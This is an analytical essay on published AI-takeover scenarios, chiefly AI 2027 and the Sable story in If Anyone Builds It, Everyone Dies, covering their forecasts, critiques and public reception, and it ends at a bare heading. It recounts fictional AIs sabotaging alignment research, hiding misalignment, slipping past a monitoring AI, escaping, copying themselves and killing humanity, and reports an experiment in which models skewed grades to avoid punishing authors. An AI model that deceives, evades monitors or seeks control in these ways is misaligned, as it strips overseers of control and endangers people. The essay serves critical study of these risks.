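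## AI 2027: a scenario with dates

*AI 2027* is full of dates, whereas the scenarios by Britain's civil servants had few exact dates and no probabilities. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, published it as a website on 3 April 2025. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 to a superintelligence at the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

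Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column by Roose. In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, he had written a shorter scenario that ran to 2026. He got many things wrong, but he foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. *AI 2027* was the sequel he had promised, as the blogger Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's co-authors were Eli Lifland, who led the all-time rankings of a RAND forecasting contest, Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

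### How the team wrote it

Lifland wrote the first draft of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* in early 2024. The team worked through the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises (war games played by discussion) and took comments from more than 100 people. The scenario comes with separate forecasts of computing power, security, the goals AI systems might have, and the dates of the main milestones.

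The story follows some of those forecasts more directly than others. In the AXRP podcast interview *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the computing figures went more or less straight into the text. But when the team started writing, 2027 was already close to Kokotajlo's median for superhuman AI, the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance of it. Moving the events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so the timeline forecast mostly explained the reasoning behind a date the team already had.

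They wrote a specific story because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". Lifland told AXRP that many people had warned that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. He hoped readers who disagreed would point to the event they thought would not happen. He also thought a story feels more urgent than an abstract argument and is easier to finish. These aims can conflict, because the details that keep people reading are often not the ones a critic needs.

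### From automated coding to two endings

In the story, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its system Agent-1 has raised the pace of research on better training methods by 50%. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace. Each system helps build a better one, which speeds up research further. AI takes over nearly all coding early in 2027, and OpenBrain has a superintelligence by December.

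Meanwhile, China has merged its AI companies' research into one national effort and steals a copy of an OpenBrain model, which leaves it only a few months behind. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging research meant to keep AI under control. Someone leaks a memo about the signs to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

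In the "race" ending, the committee chooses to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests, and companies and governments give the new system more and more control because it is so capable. In 2028, robots begin building factories that make more robots. The United States and China agree to a treaty that a jointly designed AI will enforce, but both countries' AIs are misaligned, and the treaty serves the AIs' interests. Once the AI no longer needs people to maintain it, it kills nearly all of them with a biological weapon.

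In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, and it works. This outcome depends on luck, and a small group may end up with enormous power. The authors wrote this ending second, partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were. Lifland told AXRP that they had also tried to write a version in which people had much longer to solve the problem, but could not make the international politics believable. The failed attempt was useful because it showed them which part of a good outcome they could not explain.

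Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone, as it does in the story, at below 50%, and said that many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Such a system would need very few of its resources to keep humans alive. In the story, people have already lost control for good by around the end of 2027, more than two years before the killing.

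### Who read it

Roose's column appeared on the same day as the scenario. By the project's own count, nearly a million people visited the website within weeks. The charity 80,000 Hours released a half-hour video version in July 2025, which has had several million views. Lifland said the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and mostly favourable. Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario in a comment printed on the website, while noting that nobody can foresee the future.

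Some coverage used heavily apocalyptic language. A New York Times interview with Kokotajlo was titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) and also carried the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Early in the interview, Douthat asked when Skynet would be operational.

Later that May, three months after complaining in Paris about hand-wringing over safety, JD Vance told Douthat that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The committee in the story faces the same difficulty. But AI 2027 presents the race as a cause of the disaster, while Vance gave it as a reason why stopping might be unwise.

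Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's list of posts. By then the team had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about how governments could slow the AI race. The team meant it as a recommendation, whereas they had described *AI 2027* as an attempt at prediction.

### Too many steps, too many decimals

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, objected soon after publication that so many uncertain events were very unlikely to happen in the order described. The authors never denied this, which follows from the conjunction rule. Lifland told AXRP that they had aimed for the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail. They chose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, but had to guess elsewhere. He put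 the chance that an AI would have the particular goals they gave it at perhaps 10% or 20%.

He also pointed out that a story made up only of likely events would be unrealistic. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of something startling. The best guess for any single month is that nothing startling happens, but over three years the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97^36 ≈ 67%

A realistic scenario should therefore include some improbable events, even though critics can easily attack each one. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few.

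This is a good defence of the incidental detail, but it doesn't support the steps the race ending depends on: that automated coding leads quickly to superintelligence, that the AI is misaligned and hides it well enough, and that the people in charge carry on despite the warnings.

The charge of false precision is harder to answer. A panel beside the story updates dozens of figures as the visitor scrolls, including, for 2026, $35 billion in revenue for OpenBrain and 2.5% of American power capacity devoted to AI. At the end of that year, the AI Futures Project warns that everything afterwards is much less certain, because the earlier forecasts extend existing trends and the later ones depend on AI speeding up its own development. Yet the story continues month by month in the same confident style. The authors thought the final leap, which takes all of 2027 in the story, might plausibly go five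 times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

AI 2027 argues that a vague claim can never be wrong, and it gives figures so that people can later see who was right. That is a fair reason to publish the figures, but it doesn't give readers a reason to trust them.

### The timeline model

The most technical criticism was about how the project had estimated when AI would take over coding. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. One of the project's methods extrapolated the growth in time horizons. In the faster version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

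That assumption has a strong effect. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, the one after that 4.05, and so on:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

Any number of doublings takes less than 50 months in total. Ten take about 33 months and twenty take about 44, so making the target task a thousand times longer, which adds ten doublings, delays the result by less than a year. If every doubling took five months, the same change would add more than four years.

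In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique. Titotal argued that the authors had given little reason for choosing such a curve, that their dates hardly depended on what current systems could do, and that a graph they had shared did not match their model. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that the team had changed the model in response. He also credited Peter Johnson, who had noticed problems earlier. But he thought titotal had been too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

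The team later acknowledged that titotal was right about the graph. The error affects how accurate the forecast appears. By early 2026, METR's measure was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which AI took over coding in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Anyone relying on the graph would have thought progress was well behind schedule.

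FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped write the timeline forecast but disagreed with the other forecasters from the start about when superhuman coders would arrive. In a review six months later, it recalled predicting that this would take about three times as long as the others expected (FutureSearch, 2025).

The team chose the date before it built the model, so faults in the model do not refute the scenario. But they do remove much of the published evidence for 2027, so the date now depends largely on Kokotajlo's judgement. His good forecast from 2021 gives that judgement some weight, but a single forecast is limited evidence.

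### The year in the title

Many readers took 2027 as the date the authors expected. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland had described the scenario as "something like our mode", meaning the most likely single year, and said their medians were somewhat later. Here is an invented forecast that shows how the two can differ:

| Superhuman AI arrives in | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
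| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 45% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2029, the median. This forecaster could honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 70% chance that superhuman AI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could match top experts at nearly everything was 2028. Lifland's median for superhuman coding alone was 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the name had helped focus attention on 2027 more than the team expected. Journalists also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo, although Lifland's name was next to the graphs.

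At the end of December 2025 the team published a new model, and Kokotajlo's median forecast moved to about 2030. A week later, the Guardian's headline reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Inc., a business magazine, wrote that he had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, though even in the scenario's race ending that happens in 2030. The team published a correction on 27 January. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises it as saying that they had never been confident that such AI would arrive in 2027.

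The reporting was careless, but the authors had chosen the title, and far more people see a title than read a footnote. The team did not add a prominent note about the mode to the website until November 2025.

### Marking the first year

Because AI 2027 gives dates, its predictions can be checked against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, did this in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. The table gives some of the individual results.

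| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

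Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. For example, AI agents remained unreliable in 2025 and became popular with programmers first. They admitted that some of these predictions were easy, including one about training methods that was already true when they published it.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories before combining them. Counting every prediction equally gives a more flattering result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, according to the AI Futures Project. The authors' method is sensible because the seven computing predictions overlap, and counting each one separately would give that subject too much weight.

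Outsiders also graded the predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that the software test had come "remarkably close", with a score of 82% in September 2025. That post gives Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80%, whereas the forecasters themselves gave the same model 74.5%. The difference is probably because companies often report a higher score for a version of the test in which the model makes several attempts and submits the best one. Even a prediction with a number and a date can be disputed if it does not specify how to measure the result.

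One reply on the forum LessWrong, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, objected that being right in April about that summer proves little. The commenter also thought the scenario was significantly behind schedule.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace was now "more like 75%". Their next full review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), put it at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method.

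The review also found two political errors. In the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI companies, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign that this had happened. Its biggest error was expecting AI to rise much further in the public's priorities. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no progress at all. The group thought AI had in fact become more salient and that it might have picked the wrong survey. That may be so, but fixing a measure in advance should rule out this kind of excuse.

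### Forecasts that moved both ways

The first large revision, in December 2025, moved the dates later. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" became late 2029. The team defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Three months later Kokotajlo brought that median forward to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. New models had continued METR's fast trend, and he now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. The new model Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about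 six months. Readers who see only the new date cannot tell that it rests partly on measurements of the trend and partly on his judgement of what an automated coder would need.

In August the team added two more methods because they were unsure what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their preferred method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. These estimates put the arrival of an automated coder in the spring of 2028.

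The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows well. Anthropic staff reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey that April, and with that figure the same calculation gives about 13 months. An experiment by METR suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With 1.04, the calculation gives more than three and a half years. The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that all three of its methods gave similar dates, but conceded that it might have chosen its estimates with those dates partly in mind.

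In the same update, the team decided that its future forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and his colleagues thought this more informative than guessing whether governments would intervene. This assumption also makes the forecasts harder to check, because if companies pause their work and superhuman AI has not arrived by the forecast date, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast was wrong.

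The team moved its dates earlier again late in 2026, after a new METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the direction was right but disagreed with the team's estimate, putting the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than only possible.

The technology writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that real research tasks are much messier than test problems. He found that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time in real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the curve in *AI 2027*. He praised the forecasters, who had worked without such data. His evidence counts against dates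 based on test scores alone, and it is harder to dismiss than a general remark about hype. But it covers only a few months, and he had much less data from Anthropic.

AI 2027 included a curve, so Naam could measure how far reality fell short of it, which nobody could do with the one-sentence extinction statement. Lifland had wanted more responses like Naam's, and the team had planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. He told AXRP he was disappointed that so few high-quality ones had appeared.

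### Why early successes do not confirm the ending

The race and slowdown endings share the same story until the committee votes in late 2027. Any event before then is equally likely in both, so it cannot be evidence for one over the other. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

new odds of race against slowdown = old odds × P(evidence if race) / P(evidence if slowdown)

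For OpenAI's 2025 revenue or the popularity of coding agents, the two probabilities on the right are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change.

The early predictions do count against people who expected progress to stall, which can indirectly raise the probability of disaster. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that AI will automate its own development this decade, and a 20% chance that doing so would lead to a takeover. They should put the chance of a takeover by this route at 2%. If two years of rapid progress persuade them to raise the 10% to 50%, the chance of a takeover by this route rises to 10%. They have good reason to be more worried, but their 20% stays the same because nothing they have seen is evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

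A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made the related complaint that benchmark scores and revenue can be graded precisely, but nobody has a comparable way to grade a claim that a system shares its developers' goals. *AI 2027* had made one modest prediction in this area, that 2025 would bring no unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. The grading post left open whether this prediction had held, because in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting.

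The political misses matter here as well, because the race ending depends on both the political and the technical predictions. The committee presses on because China has stayed close behind by nationalising its research and stealing a model. By August 2026 the nationalisation had not happened on schedule, while the technical predictions were doing fairly well.

### The crash of 2028

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by James van Geelen and Alap Shah. They called it a scenario, not a prediction. In their story, AI agents take over work that people pay for because they find it tedious, first travel booking, then financial advice, tax and routine legal work. Well-paid staff lose their jobs, push down wages elsewhere and struggle to pay their mortgages. Failing software companies default on their loans. American unemployment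 reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index falls by 38%.

The story drew millions of views, and shares in several large technology and financial companies fell. Newspapers reported that Citrini had caused the fall. The story may well have contributed, but share prices respond to many things, and investors were already nervous about AI. Unlike readers of *AI 2027*, investors could act on the story within minutes by selling.

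Critics in the Economist and the Financial Times attacked the economics behind van Geelen and Shah's "Ghost GDP", output that keeps growing but never reaches ordinary people. Everything an economy produces is also somebody's income. If that income goes to the owners of AI companies, they will spend or invest much of it, and if they hoard it, sales and output should fall. Demand could slump, but output would be unlikely to keep rising for long if it did, and governments and central banks would probably respond.

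## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: an argument with a story inside

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also wrote a detailed story of an AI takeover, but they put it in the middle of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and told readers not to rest the book's argument on it. The book came out on 16 September 2025. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Within about a week of publication, Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the book at number eight in Apple's nonfiction chart.

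The first part argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The second part, chapters 7 to 9, tells a story in which an invented AI called Sable does so. The third calls for a treaty to halt AI progress, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and military strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort.

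Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story "isn't a prediction". *Why did you pick this setup?* calls it an illustration that ties together the abstract arguments of the first part, which "are what ultimately carry the case".

### Predicting the winner without the moves

The book's introduction separates easy predictions from hard ones. Quirk quotes two of its examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, though nobody knows which numbers will come up. An ice cube put into hot water will melt, even if nobody can say where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

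Another page on the website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, applies the idea to chess. Yudkowsky and Soares could easily predict that Stockfish 17, a program far stronger than any human, would beat them, even though they could not predict its moves without playing as well as it does.

The logic is sound, because an outcome can be likely even when every path to it is improbable. If 990 of 1,000 equally likely paths end in extinction, extinction is 99% likely. But the Sable story follows only one path, so it cannot show whether the number is 990 or nine. Yudkowsky and Soares write that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing. That is probably true, but even a hundred would not establish the proportion, because an optimist could write a hundred in which people survive.

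People are sure Stockfish would beat an amateur because chess programs have beaten amateurs in a vast number of games. There is no such record for a superintelligence, so the book has to rely on argument to make readers equally sure that it would win.

### What the comparison with chess needs

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) identifies three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before AI becomes superhuman.

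A chess program tries to win because its programmers built it to, and when it wins, its opponent loses. Anyone who applies this example to AI has to argue that the AI would have a particular goal and that the goal would conflict with human survival. The claim on the chess page is only that a smarter AI is more likely to reach "whatever destination" it steers toward, without specifying what that destination is. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a superintelligence with goals incompatible with human survival would win, but sees only a 40% chance that it would have such goals. They should put the chance of losing to one at about 40% (0.99 × 0.4), however convincing they find the chess example.

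The book gives a chapter to each of three further claims, which *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* summarises. The first is that training an AI to be effective also makes it pursue goals of its own. The second is that those goals will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended. The third is that small differences are enough for the AI to prefer a world without people.

Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, thought most of the intelligent disagreement was about the first claim. Many people expect companies to build a much better ChatGPT that answers questions brilliantly but has no long-term goals, and she found that the book barely argued against this. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* makes the same complaint, but a note added to a later repost describes an Anthropic experiment that counts against that expectation. Models graded transcripts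 after being told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and about 74% of their grades were positive. When positive grades led to punishment instead, only 3% of grades were positive. The models had a consistent leaning that interfered with the task, but this is far from a plan that lasts for years.

To support the second claim, the book compares training with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced a species that uses contraception. Collier replied in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that today's AI systems learn from human writing and that their misbehaviour so far has had familiar motives. For example, chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps customers.

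On the third, Transformer's *Book Review* asked why humans keep monkeys around if a more capable species has no use for a weaker one. A reader replied in the comments that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species as a side effect. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks harm requires hatred, but it doesn't support the claim in the book's title that everyone dies, because endangered species are still alive.

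Whether greater intelligence would bring power is a separate question. Chess players start with equal pieces, know all the rules and can see the whole board. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls chess "a poor model", because wars and elections may be too complex for anyone to predict and control, however clever they are.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, raises the problem of unfair games. It puts the program AlphaZero at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, which rates chess players' strength, and values a pawn at about 200 points. A queen is conventionally worth nine pawns, or 1,800 points at that rate, so AlphaZero without its queen would play like a decent club player rated 1,700. Against a grandmaster rated 2,500, the Elo formula gives it an expected score of

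1 / (1 + 10^((2,500 − 1,700) / 400)) = 1/101 ≈ 1%

The conversion is very rough, because the value of a piece in rating points depends on who is playing. But it shows that the starting position, as well as skill, affects who wins. An AI on a company's servers starts without an army or factories, and it needs electricity that people supply.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the Aztecs did not know guns were possible, and that a modern army would easily defeat one from the 1800s. Piper was convinced, though she preferred to compare humanity to small children who plot against a parent and give themselves away without knowing how. In all these cases the stronger side already has the guns or owns the house. Humanity's rise over other animals is a better example, because humans began with few physical advantages. But that rise took a very long time, and no other animal was monitoring humans for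 signs of trouble. Piper's more practical answer is that companies are already giving AI agents the means to act in the world, because agents are more useful that way.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cares most about what happens before AI becomes superhuman. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he largely accepts that a superintelligence built with today's methods, in a world like today's, would be extremely dangerous. But he argues that by the time anyone can build one, researchers may have spent years studying the failures of weaker but still very capable systems, and may have those systems' help. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that this would not change the result, and Shlegeris complains that the book barely explains why.

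### The story of Sable

In the near future, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which becomes much cleverer when it runs on many chips at once. Galvanic runs it on all its chips for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems, while a smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts. Sable drifts into a way of thinking the smaller AI does not recognise, and decides to escape. It arranges for its new aims to survive in the weaker version that Galvanic releases to the public.

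Copies of that version find each other, steal the model and run it on rented servers. They gather stolen cryptocurrency and human helpers, some of whom think Sable is their boyfriend. Sable still needs people to maintain its data centres, so instead of killing everyone it secretly causes a pandemic that leaves people with cancer. Governments and companies give it enormous computing power to look for cures, and put AI to work in place of the sick. Eventually Sable makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs people, who die either because it kills them or as a side effect of its industry.

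The story explains how an AI could overcome a large initial disadvantage. Sable starts with almost nothing, and frightened people give it most of what it needs. It also gains the ability to keep running without human maintenance, the last of RAND's four conditions, before humanity dies.

Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose a slow route for Sable's expansion. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say it is entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, but that readers would have found such a fast story harder to believe. They are less sure of the technologies in the final chapter, which *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes as speculative guesses at what physics allows.

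### Reviewers on the story

Shlegeris rejected the book's conclusion, but he thought the takeover story was "solid" and the first two parts were the best available introduction to the subject for a general reader. Piper recommended the book to people who doubt that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, because it carefully shows how many options Sable has.

Scott Alexander recommended the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, but called the story "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He wrote that each twist in Sable's story gives readers another chance to decide that it sounds crazy. He preferred the duller plot of *AI 2027*, in which people hand over the economy to AI because it makes business sense, though he is not impartial because he helped to write it. James Ball was much harsher in his *Spectator* article *The end is nigh* (2025). He found "third-rate sci-fi" and complained that the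 book skips over how anyone would get to such an AI and why safeguards must fail.

Alexander objected mainly to the technique that makes Sable suddenly cleverer when it runs on more chips. He expects many competing AIs to rise gradually, and he thought it too convenient that the technique instead produces one AI that becomes dangerous at a single moment. He wrote that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, it is their real disagreement with everyone else and they should defend it. Shlegeris noticed the same point but minded less. He thought a real company would probably have increased the number of chips in steps, though a careless one might have ended up in much the same trouble.

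Clara Collier, who also takes the risk seriously, wrote that "Details matter", because different stories of takeover call for different policies. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from failures, and the case for banning it is weaker. Yudkowsky had told her that his argument does not depend on a fast jump. Collier later admitted on LessWrong that she had described the premise too strongly, but still held that the story makes no sense without a radical break between the first such AI and earlier systems.

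On this evidence, the story clarified the dispute, at least among people who already worried about AI. Alexander, Shlegeris and Collier all focused on the same step in the plot, which had been less visible in the general argument, and each could say how much depended on it. Ball was not part of that group, and the plot seems only to have made him take the book less seriously.

The authors defend their story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They expect the real future to be full of strange details that would sound absurd in a story, so they left such details out. They also invite unconvinced readers to write their own account of how things go, and say that optimistic stories tend to make the AI either too easy to align or too powerless. The challenge is fair, but it leaves out Shlegeris's reason for hope, that people may get better at the problem before they face a superintelligence.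 An essay called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects to the whole method, arguing that the book offers parables instead of stating its premises and ways to test them.

AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute film that kept the plot but changed some of the technical details. Its notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain that the book gives Sable several abilities that the best current models lack, and that the filmmakers wanted an AI closer to existing ones.

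### A survey at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a public lecture about the book at Harvard, and the audience answered a survey before and after it. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

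About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both completed surveys for 89 of them. For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded".

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because it can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer, six gave a lower one, and the other 54 gave the same answer.

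Survey respondents also said whether they agreed with the one-sentence 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%.

| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
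|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject.) Newcomers and experts had started with similar estimates, so the evening left their estimates slightly further apart. It also left people more confident on average. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, but only two experts changed their answers, and people rated their own expertise. Those who already knew the arguments also had less to learn from hearing them again.

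The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate before Soares spoke was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. About 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll, and 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey, had agreed with the extinction statement. Most sceptics presumably did not attend, so the results cannot show how they would react.

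There was also no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a lecture on something else. Without one, the survey cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering twice, or of sitting in a room with a persuasive speaker and a sympathetic crowd. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, which anonymous answers only partly remove. They did not survey the audience again weeks later, so the change may have been short-lived.

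Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the paper, and he leads an organisation that campaigns for the public to take this risk seriously. The paper does report the experts' results and a long list of limitations. But its question, taken from the 2023 survey of researchers, added the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. A person who answers 70% on that assumption, but sees an even chance that governments will step in and remove the danger, would put the overall risk at 35%.

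The survey also cannot show whether a story like Sable's changes minds, because everyone heard the same talk and discussion. Message tests on the general public can compare texts by assigning them to participants at random.

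## Experiments that measured how the public responds

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement expected talk of extinction to draw people's attention away from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by comparing people who had just read headlines about extinction with people who had not.

### Headlines about extinction

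Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 with participants from Prolific. Study 1 (February) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans. In each study, one group saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style consistent across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

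Participants then rated AI's *capability* to cause various outcomes, the *likelihood* of those outcomes within ten years, and their *impact* if they happened. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, about three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so Hoes and Gilardi also calculated P values adjusted for the number of hypotheses.

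The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. On a five-point scale the rating rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, and both results survived the adjustment. On a ten-point scale in Study 3 it rose by 0.31, and this result did not survive (adjusted P = 0.25). The ten-point result is also smaller than it looks, because a five-point scale has four steps from bottom to top and a ten-point scale has nine:

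0.25 / 4 ≈ 6% of the scale

0.31 / 9 ≈ 3% of the scale

The capability question also conflated two things, because people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after Study 1, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

If the distraction hypothesis is right, the extinction headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table gives those ratings.

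| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of those increases is statistically reliable. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, the largest change in the table, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis could reasonably have cited this fall, but it did not reappear in the larger Study 3. In every group of Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

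These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that people who hear about extinction stop worrying about bias or fraud. But the hypothesis is about limited attention, and people could rate both dangers highly. Asking them to choose between the two would test this better. The experiments also measured responses immediately after people saw five headlines, not after months of news coverage. Critics such as Bender and Hanna were worried at least as much about regulators' attention, and nobody has tested regulators in this way.

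### Ten arguments and a text about music

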